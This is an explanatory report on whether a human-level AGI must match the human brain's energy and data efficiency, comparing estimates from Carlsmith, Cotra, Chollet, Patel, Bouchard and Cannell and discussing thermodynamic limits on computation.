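# Would a human-level AGI be far more efficient than today's AI, and is human-like intelligence a feasible target?

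## What efficiency means here, and the argument in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some authors also require that it learn new tasks as people do. The companies that hope to build AGI work mostly with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict a vast body of text one token at a time (a token is on average somewhat less than one English word). They then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from trial and reward instead of imitation.

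The human brain, the only working example of general intelligence, runs on about 20 watts, and a person learns language from a few hundred million words at most. Frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and draw megawatts of power. Some people infer from this contrast that a true AGI would have to be far more efficient than any existing AI system and is therefore a long way off. Others conclude that AGI could one day be cheap, that the comparison is unfair, or that it has no bearing on what machines will be able to do. They disagree partly because "efficiency" can refer to at least five quantities in this debate.

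### Five quantities under one word

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. A kettle draws about 2,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a brain, but for only about three minutes. One boil therefore uses about as much energy as a brain does in five hours.

Energy per operation is the energy used by a single elementary step, much like a car's fuel use per kilometre. For computers, the usual step is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers quote joules per FLOP or the inverse, FLOP per joule.

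Energy per task is the total energy used to complete a task. It depends on both the number of operations and the energy each one uses, so a program that needs few operations can use less energy on inefficient hardware than a program that needs many operations on efficient hardware.

The computation spent on learning is all the computation a learner does before it is ready to work. In machine learning, this is far more than the computation needed to do the task once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more.

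Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of driving, which a teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, or more, for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's sixteen years of moving about in the world are counted as data too.

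Even careful authors mix up these quantities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a research roadmap that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, compares the roughly 50 gigawatt-hours used to train a frontier model with the 20 watts of a brain. The first figure is energy and the second is power, so they can't be compared directly. Over 32 years, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 5.6 megawatt-hours, and the training run takes some 9,000 times as much.

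### Estimating the brain's computation

A brain's power use in watts is easy to measure, but its operations are not, because a brain does not work in FLOP. Most of this debate relies on a figure from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the research funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He asked how many FLOP per second (FLOP/s) would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software.

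The exercise estimates how much computation is enough, which may be more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares it to planning a bridge with only one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but it does not show how few a better design would need.

The main method builds up from signals between cells. A neuron fires by sending an electrical spike along its fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it influences other neurons. Anatomists count about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, and most estimates put the synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith takes an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100, but firing costs energy, and by one calculation that Carlsmith cites an average of 1.8 spikes per second would need more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the two gives

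(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

Carlsmith then estimates how much computation each of those events requires. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which is one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A separate estimate for computing when neurons fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith guesses that learning also fits within this range, and that the brain's other forms of signalling, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, do not add much.

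Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. In 2020, a single graphics processor costing about $10,000 could already perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned that enough computing power would not by itself produce brain-like AI, because someone still had to create the software.

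The true uncertainty is wider than this range of four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000). Neuroscientists cannot record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so they cannot check whether a simple model of the neuron leaves out something that matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better instruments might not resolve this uncertainty. When the researchers Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and alter anything, they found interesting patterns but no adequate account of how the chip processed information.

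In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith lists reasons the estimate could be higher or lower. Scaling up one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each of them may be unnecessary, which would lower the estimate. Cross-checks do not narrow the range much. Scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second if the retina only detects edges and motion, but 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s if one starts from neural networks that predict its actual output. The Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit can take at a given temperature, sets a rough ceiling of about 10²² erasures per second for a 20-watt brain.

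This uncertainty carries over to the brain's energy per operation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, but across Carlsmith's main range it can be up to a hundred times higher or lower. Any precise ratio between brains and chips on this measure depends on which FLOP/s estimate is used.

### From one second to a lifetime

The step from running a brain to training one is short. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity. Then

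10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

With Carlsmith's full range in place of the central figure, the answer runs from 10²² to 10²⁶.

Cotra did not much trust this number as a guide to what AI would need. Even supposing it was the right starting point, she centred her estimate a thousand times higher, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Models of the time already used far more data than a person does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also be born with useful priors, meaning what a learner knows or assumes before seeing any data, such as what a face looks like. And if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, several rich companies could have afforded a transformative model before 2020, but none had produced one.

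The comparison also depends on whether evolution counts as part of a person's learning. A contributor to the forum LessWrong suggested in *How Does the Human Brain Compare to Deep Learning on Sample Efficiency?* that most of the learning may have happened during evolution, and that a person's own learning is closer to fine-tuning, the light retraining of a finished model. Cotra roughly estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history used a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than the lifetime figure.

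The numbers for machines are no firmer, because leading developers rarely publish them. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) uses the memory and speed of available chips to estimate about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, loosely comparable to synapses) and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining for the largest models of 2026. Patel guesses 5 trillion parameters. The research group Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, and in its list of large models it labels some estimates for closed systems "speculative". Nesov puts the power draw of one rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips at 140 kilowatts. He calculates that one rack has enough memory to hold a model of 10 trillion parameters, though it would serve many users at once.

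| | Human brain | Frontier AI system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power in use | 20 W (measured) | 140 kW per rack (hardware requirement; one rack per model is a guess) |
| Synapses or parameters | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (estimate) | about 10¹³ parameters (guess) |
| Words or tokens seen | about 2 × 10⁸ by adulthood (rough estimate) | 10¹³ to over 10¹⁴ tokens (guess) |
| Learning computation | about 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly 10²² to 10²⁶ (guess) | about 10²⁷ FLOP, pretraining only (guess) |

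For one 2026 system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, we can estimate training compute from published figures instead of guessing. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports a training set of 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining.

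DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 165,000 times as many tokens as a person encounters, but used only about ten times as much computation. That difference in computation is well within Carlsmith's margin of error. By these figures, the brain performs thousands of times more operations per word than the model does, although much of that activity goes to seeing, moving and other bodily functions. People may need less data partly because their brains do more computation per word. In the discussion of *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), one participant expects that whatever is missing for human-like learning will need more computation. So a machine could become much more sample-efficient but need more computation to train.

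### Human-level and human-like

In this report, a *human-level* system can do what people can do, however much energy or data it needs. A *human-like* system can do and learn what people can, using roughly as much energy and data as a person. A model that drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer after training on every contract ever put online is human-level at that task. To be human-like, it would have to learn the task from about as much reading as a law student does, using about as much energy as the student gets from food.

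Carlsmith makes a related distinction between the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks by any means and the computation needed to perform them in a brain-like way. His second category depends on how the system works internally. "Human-like", as defined here, refers only to a system's inputs and outputs, so a machine built on quite different principles from a brain could still qualify.

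### The argument

The sceptical case joins claims that different people defend, and few of them hold all of it. Put as premises, it runs:

1. Human intelligence is very efficient in its use of energy and data.
2. An AGI must match people in this efficiency as well as in what it can do.
3. Present AI systems fall short of human efficiency by orders of magnitude.
4. So human-like intelligence, and AGI with it, is not a realistic near-term target.

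Few dispute that people are efficient. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models use. Zador and colleagues call the gap architectural, meaning that scaling alone is unlikely to close it. One long-term goal in their roadmap is an AI supercomputer that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. However, they do not conclude that AGI is far off, and they accept that scaling may well continue to bring gains.

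The disputed claim is that an AGI must be efficient, and this can be a matter of definition. Mawhorter argues in *AI Learning Efficiency* that the intelligence of a system without the capacity to learn efficiently "would by definition be narrow". Anyone who defines AGI this way can accept that an inefficient system might do every job a person does and still not call it AGI. Without that definition, the argument needs evidence that inefficient learning limits what a system can do. Otherwise its conclusion applies only to human-like systems, not to all human-level ones. The argument also needs a claim about how fast efficiency is improving, since even a gap of several orders of magnitude could close soon if progress is fast.

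People resist the argument, or use it to support the opposite conclusion, in four main ways. Some treat the brain as a "proof of concept", as Epoch AI puts it when describing Cotra's method. They argue that if 20 watts and one childhood are enough for general intelligence, a much more efficient AGI is possible. Others say the data gap is mostly an unfair comparison, because a child inherits the results of evolution while a network starts from random numbers. Patel considers the data gap real and enormous but doubts that it matters for much paid work, since a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A fourth group accepts the gap but argues that algorithms and chips are improving fast enough to close much of it soon.

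## The view that general intelligence requires far more efficient learning than today's AI has

François Chollet has given the fullest defence of the claim that an AGI must learn as efficiently as people do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019 when he was an AI researcher at Google, he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skills. By this standard, a chess program that beats every human player is highly skilled but may have almost no intelligence, because its programmers or training data supplied everything it needed for that one game.

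### Intelligence as the efficiency of acquiring skill

Chollet's definition relates skill to four other quantities. The scope is the range of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system. Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the final test differ from those the system practised on. Simplified, the score for one task is

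skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these scores over the whole scope.

Suppose two learners start with the same priors, worth 10 units of information, and reach the same skill on the same test, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One needed 20 units of experience and the other 20,000. The quick learner scores 0.5 ÷ 30 and the slow one 0.5 ÷ 20,010, which is about 670 times lower. Now suppose the slow learner's developers add training data until almost nothing in the test is new to it, and the generalisation difficulty drops to 0.01. The slow learner's score falls at least another fiftyfold, even though it does as well on the test as before.

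Learning more skills does not raise the score much either, because the score is an average of efficiencies, not a count of abilities. By this measure, a system that learns ten thousand skills is no more intelligent than one that learns ten equally inefficiently. In this sense, a system that needs a lot of data is narrow however much it can do. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, argues that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, which hides how well the system itself generalises. It defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, which it takes to mean that the system can adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate.

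This is why an exam can be a better test of a person than of a machine. People have at most a few decades to prepare, so a high mark is good evidence that someone learns well. A model may get the same mark because it has read trillions of tokens. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes this difference using psychologists' distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and practised technique, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about something new. Its author once expected that human-level results on the SAT, the American college entrance test, would mean AGI, but language models then did very well on the SAT while remaining mediocre at many other tasks.

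The definition is harder to put into practice because, in its full form, it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, which no general method can compute. Chollet's own test, the ARC puzzles, instead requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples, using only basic knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or early childhood. It is also unclear whether efficient learning is one ability. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions whether learning to drive, solving an ARC puzzle, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematical problem are the same skill. If they are not, a machine could be quicker than people at some of them and far slower at others, and its average would depend on the choice of tasks.

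### Why more data might not make up the difference

There are also practical reasons to think that slow learning will hold machines back. Peter Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four. He chose those figures to be absurdly high, and thinks the real number is at least ten to a hundred times smaller. In *AI Learning Efficiency* he argues that the methods behind large language models cannot produce a competent speaker from so few words. A system that managed it would have to use different techniques or start from a model already trained on much more data. Mawhorter concludes that AGI needs fundamental breakthroughs, which spending on larger language models will not bring. He also thinks the race to build data centres delays AGI by drawing researchers and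 money away from other approaches. But a child's ability to learn language from fewer words does not show what a system trained on more data will be unable to do.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, tries to supply that missing step. The main example is AlphaStar, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. It then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time, by Bouchard's estimate. Bouchard assumes that a human professional has practiced for 23 years in total, equivalent to 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Even with this generous assumption, the human learned more than 2,500 times faster.

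Bouchard then argues that developers cannot simply provide 2,500 times more data, because for many skills the data do not exist. Therapists almost never record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and negotiators rarely let outsiders watch. Some factory tools have never appeared in a video. Electricity is another limit. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation assumes that reinforcement learning stays as wasteful as it was in 2025.

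The world also changes while the machine is learning. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a best-of-five match played in one sitting, but Bouchard expects that it would lose a best-of-100 match spread over a month, because the human would study its habits and AlphaStar would learn nothing. The top league had only about 200 players in each region, who met AlphaStar repeatedly, and some leading players suspect that its win rate levelled off because opponents were learning its habits. The evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates how a system can match people when tested and fall behind them later.

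Bouchard's last reason is weaker now than when she gave it in November 2025. She asked why language models, having read almost everything, had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. So systems that learn inefficiently can make discoveries. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers and the system can practise as much as its owner can afford, so their success there is little evidence of how well they would do at psychotherapy.

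Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes how inefficiently today's AI models learn. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds at a task some of the time, so developers first pay people to demonstrate the task. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write model answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit such experts, advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. The model may then attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

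Patel's second example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to control robots in complex, open-ended work. AI systems do better when the task is fixed. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

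Patel answers the objection that human learners have a head start, from evolution and years of ordinary life, by comparing how people and models learn an additional skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but by Patel's account a pretrained model still does, even though it has had an education too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar diagnosis in a November 2025 interview with Patel, saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this the most fundamental problem.

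Patel's figures measure what developers buy, which may be far more than a model needs. A company that sells a model to millions of customers wants it to be reliable, and hiring another hundred experts may cost less than finding a way to do without them. Patel also cites an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and infers from it that data drive most AI progress. He argues that rivals can copy data by querying a public model but cannot copy training tricks that way. But rivals can learn those tricks by reading published research and hiring each other's staff, so the short lag is weak evidence. The argument about the next skill is stronger, because it does not depend on how one counts the data a person receives in childhood.

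### How far away this puts AGI

People who share this premise differ widely on when AGI will arrive. Mawhorter gives no date. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000, and possibly below 1 in 10,000. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected "actual AGI", meaning systems that learn on the job as people do, within a decade or two. He shortened that forecast in November 2026. Sutskever thinks current methods will keep improving and then "peter out", but he believes better learning is achievable and has founded a company to pursue it.

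The difference comes from their views on how soon someone will find a better way to learn, which the premise does not address. Bouchard comes close to admitting this when she writes that the missing knowledge might arrive soon or might take more than a century, and that there is no particular reason to expect it soon. That is a reason for uncertainty, but it is hard to see how it leads to odds of 1 in 10,000.

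### A definition, a prediction or a claim about jobs

"An AGI would learn efficiently" can mean three things. It can be a definition of AGI, as it is for ARC Prize. It can be a prediction that no inefficient learner will ever match people in every area. Or it can be a claim that people's jobs consist largely of learning new things, so only a quick learner can do them.

Defining general intelligence by efficient learning is reasonable, but other definitions are possible. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, reject the efficiency requirement. They require breadth across many fields and depth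 within them, and argue that current language models already have both. Erika Johnson reports for the University of California that they see efficiency as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of it.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and his co-authors deny that even humans are general. They argue that evolution specialised humans for the tasks that mattered to their survival. They would drop the term AGI and judge systems by how many new tasks they can learn and how quickly. This keeps most of what Chollet cares about and avoids a dispute over the word "general".

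Mawhorter argues that a poor learner's intelligence would be narrow by definition, but this is not the usual meaning of "narrow". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that "narrow AI" ordinarily means a system that performs a fixed set of tasks in a limited domain. A model that drafts contracts, writes software and proves theorems is not narrow in that sense, even if it learned each skill inefficiently. Someone who hears that AI will remain narrow may expect it to remain limited in what it can do, but Mawhorter's definition doesn't support that conclusion.

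A system might do every job that exists today as well as a competent person but need a million examples to learn a new one. ARC Prize would not call this system AGI. It would meet what ARC Prize calls the consensus definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The foundation considers that a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Two forecasters could agree that this system will arrive in 2035, and on all its effects on wages and employment, yet disagree about whether it is AGI. ARC Prize's definition therefore can't be used to predict when machines will match human output.

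How soon the system could take on new work would depend on how often that work comes up. If an insurer introduced a kind of claim that arises a million times a day around the world, the system could have its million examples within a day, and every copy of it could then do the job. At a thousand claims a day, collecting the examples would take almost three years, and at ten a day, about 270 years. People would still do the rare and recent work, along with any work that changes faster than the examples accumulate. The wait could be much shorter where a computer can generate practice problems and check the answers.

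Bouchard would say that the case is impossible. In her view, having a skill means being able to adapt when circumstances change, and nearly every occupation changes continually, so a system that could not adapt would not really be doing the existing jobs. Patel argued much the same in December 2025. He wrote that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and context learned on the job, that these differ from day to day, and that nobody could automate even a single job by building in a fixed set of skills. Sutskever accordingly pictures a superintelligence as a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and is sent out to learn a profession, whereas AGI is usually pictured as a finished mind that already knows every profession.

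This is the form of the argument that bears on when AGI will arrive, because it concerns what machines will be able to do. It can also be tested against evidence, and the answer may differ from job to job. By June 2026, Patel himself called it more a question about the nature of jobs than about AI research. He thought developers could train models in advance for common office tasks, but that other jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

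According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Bouchard thinks this cannot work, because research changes more than almost any other occupation and a system that adapts slowly could not do it. If she is wrong about AI research, an inefficient learner could help design an efficient one, and the gap that she and Patel describe would be a poor guide to how long AGI will take.

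## The view that human intelligence is already near the limit of efficiency

Chollet and Patel treat human efficiency as a standard machines have yet to meet. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, thinks it is also close to the best any conventional computer could do. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that evolution has already found most of the possible efficiency gains, so engineers who match the brain will have little room to improve on it. His argument starts from the minimum energy that physics requires a computation to use when it erases a bit.

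### The least energy a computation can use

Imagine a box containing one gas molecule. If the molecule is in the left half, the box stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Erasing the bit means making it a 0 whatever it was before. One way is to push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle of the box, which leaves the molecule only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps striking the piston and resists it. At a constant temperature T, the work of halving the volume V is

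kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to the energy of a single molecule. The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. Erasure reduces the bit's two possible states to one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the bit loses.

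Real computers use far more energy than this Landauer limit, partly because of noise. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes carries it over. A higher barrier makes these errors rarer. Cannell gives figures in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A switch that uses 0.02 eV, roughly the Landauer limit, ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV it fails 1% of the time, and at 1 eV about once in 10²⁵ operations. A chip with 10 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks. Cannell therefore takes about 1 eV, some fifty times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

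Moving data takes even more energy. Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip can take about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules), according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a paper on brain-inspired networks. Fetching the same two numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

### Energy, wiring and size

The brain's most common operation happens at a synapse, where the effect of an arriving spike depends on the strength of the connection. Cannell treats this as a multiplication that the cell performs with a flow of charged particles instead of digits. With few particles the result is noisy, so precision requires many. He estimates that 8-bit precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 0.1 eV each. For all the synapses in a brain, that adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

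The choice of 8 bits matters a great deal because each extra bit roughly quadruples the number of particles in Cannell's formula. He defends 8 bits partly by noting that artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn, but the measurements he cites from real synapses average only about 5 bits. Synapses with 5 bits would need about 1/64 as many particles. Cannell replies that synapses vary, and that the most precise ones would still use most of the energy.

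Cannell estimates the energy used by wiring by treating a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies. He assumes that a signal uses the energy needed for a reliable bit at every tile. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what engineers measure on real chips. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, and if each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring uses about 1 watt, or a tenth of that if the signals can be less reliable.

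Together, synapses and wiring would need between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, which by his estimates is 5 to 50 times the minimum for a conventional machine of its size and layout.

A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell thinks the brain's radius is probably ten times larger than it strictly has to be, and at most a hundred times. But shrinking it would concentrate the heat. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, with the same power and no cooling except radiation, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. An animal can't have a much denser brain because its blood has to carry the heat to the skin. Heat limits engineers less, because they can pump coolant through a machine and put the radiator anywhere.

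### Speed, circuits and learning

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than the clock of a computer chip. Cannell argues that this slowness saves energy. Every operation uses energy, so a brain running a thousand times faster would draw about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. The brain instead devotes its energy to an enormous memory, all of which it can use at once, because each synapse both stores a connection strength and computes with it.

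A graphics processor makes the opposite trade-off. Cannell estimates that a single processor in 2021 could perform enough operations per second to run a brain-sized network, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. An operator would therefore need about 1,000 processors, which could run 1,000 copies of the network at once, though none would think much faster than a person.

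The efficiency of the brain's circuits, meaning how few steps and parts they need for a task, is harder to measure. People can recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step of neural processing takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes a dozen to a hundred successive steps. Artificial networks that learn from natural images tend to develop the same simple feature detectors as the first visual area of the cortex. Cannell concludes that evolution and engineering, which search in very different ways, have converged on similar and nearly optimal solutions.

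But evolution could only choose among methods that a slow brain can run. A commenter on the essay points out that a programmer with only two clock cycles to compute a sine has to look it up in a huge stored table, while 200 cycles are enough to calculate it with almost no memory. Some ways of reasoning may need thousands of quick steps in a row, which no brain could use. Cannell answers that parallel methods usually save energy once the energy used to move data is counted, but this doesn't rule out a machine that combines a large parallel processor with a small fast one.

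Cannell finds no sign that the brain learns inefficiently when he compares it with the deep-learning systems of 2021. He thinks those systems had arguably caught up with people in recognising images. In the board game Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached human champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. However, it considered at least ten times as many imagined positions for each move than a professional would, so it learned less from each position. In language, he estimates that models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance.

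These comparisons show that the brain was at least as good a learner as the machines of 2021, but not that it is near a limit, because both might be far from one. Another commenter makes the same point about the whole essay, noting that brains and deep-learning systems could both be inefficient by orders of magnitude. Cannell's case is therefore most specific about energy and much weaker about circuits and learning.

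### What would follow from a near-optimal brain

If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit allows, chips could improve by a further million times after matching it. Cannell thinks this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and far less if AI systems did the engineering. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain was about that far from the limit. Cannell believes Yudkowsky relied on this gap to argue that an AI slightly smarter than people could quickly become vastly smarter.

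If Cannell is right about the brain, chips will match its efficiency only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. By then engineers will have made most of the possible improvements, so an AGI could not make itself much more capable by designing better conventional chips. Cannell also expects such an AGI to need a brain-like design, with memory and computation in the same place, and something like an upbringing.

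Cannell did not conclude that AGI was far away. In 2022 he wrote that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 graphics processors in roughly a month, for about $1 million. The model would run as 1,000 agents, each using a kilowatt or less. That is up to 100 times the power he attributes to a brain, so this AGI would reach human-level intelligence well before its energy use was human-like. In 2023 he forecast smooth but drastic progress towards a "singularity" around 2048.

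Critics also dispute the inference that AI will improve slowly because brains are already efficient. An AI could become more capable through better code, longer training or more chips, without any single chip becoming more efficient. Cannell accepts that missing knowledge of algorithms is holding AGI back, but he expects only limited gains from software once that knowledge is found. He also points out that chip factories take time to expand, and wrote in 2023 that Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best processors a year.

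### The dispute over wires

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, April 2023) disputes the physics, arguing that a reliable bit need not dissipate fifty times the Landauer limit. A computer needs a high energy barrier to hold the bit securely, but physics allows it to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to escape as heat. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with flows of particles. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at less than 0.32 eV, against about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analogue version.

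The same post argues that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since moving is not erasing. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light in a fibre and current in a superconductor come close to this ideal on Earth. Cannell considers optical parts too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. He may be right, but these are judgements about engineering, and both obstacles may eventually be overcome. In the discussion he agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation".

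That concession still leaves his wire formula, which he applies to conventional machines. Physicists who commented on the original essay had a different explanation for the energy that wires use. Sending a signal means charging the wire, which takes

½ × C × V²

where C is the wire's capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. For typical wires at 1 volt this gives about 70 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's figure. But in the standard formula, half the voltage means a quarter of the energy, and the Landauer limit plays no part.

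Cannell thought the two results were too close to be a coincidence. One critic suggested a simpler reason, that most wires have similar capacitance per millimetre because it depends only weakly on the proportions of a wire and its insulation, and designers choose similar proportions. This explanation is better because it also shows how to use less energy. The critic calculated that replacing the salty fluid with copper and using thinner cores and more insulation would cut the energy of a nerve signal by a factor of about 12, although copper is toxic to living cells.

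The brain is either close to optimal or about a million times worse, depending on whether a signal must use a minimum amount of energy for every nanometre it travels. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. A spike travels along an insulated nerve fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation, and Merkle estimated that each jump uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit for a single bit. Cannell takes the jump to be a millimetre long and divides its energy by the million nanometres in it, which gives about twice the limit per nanometre.

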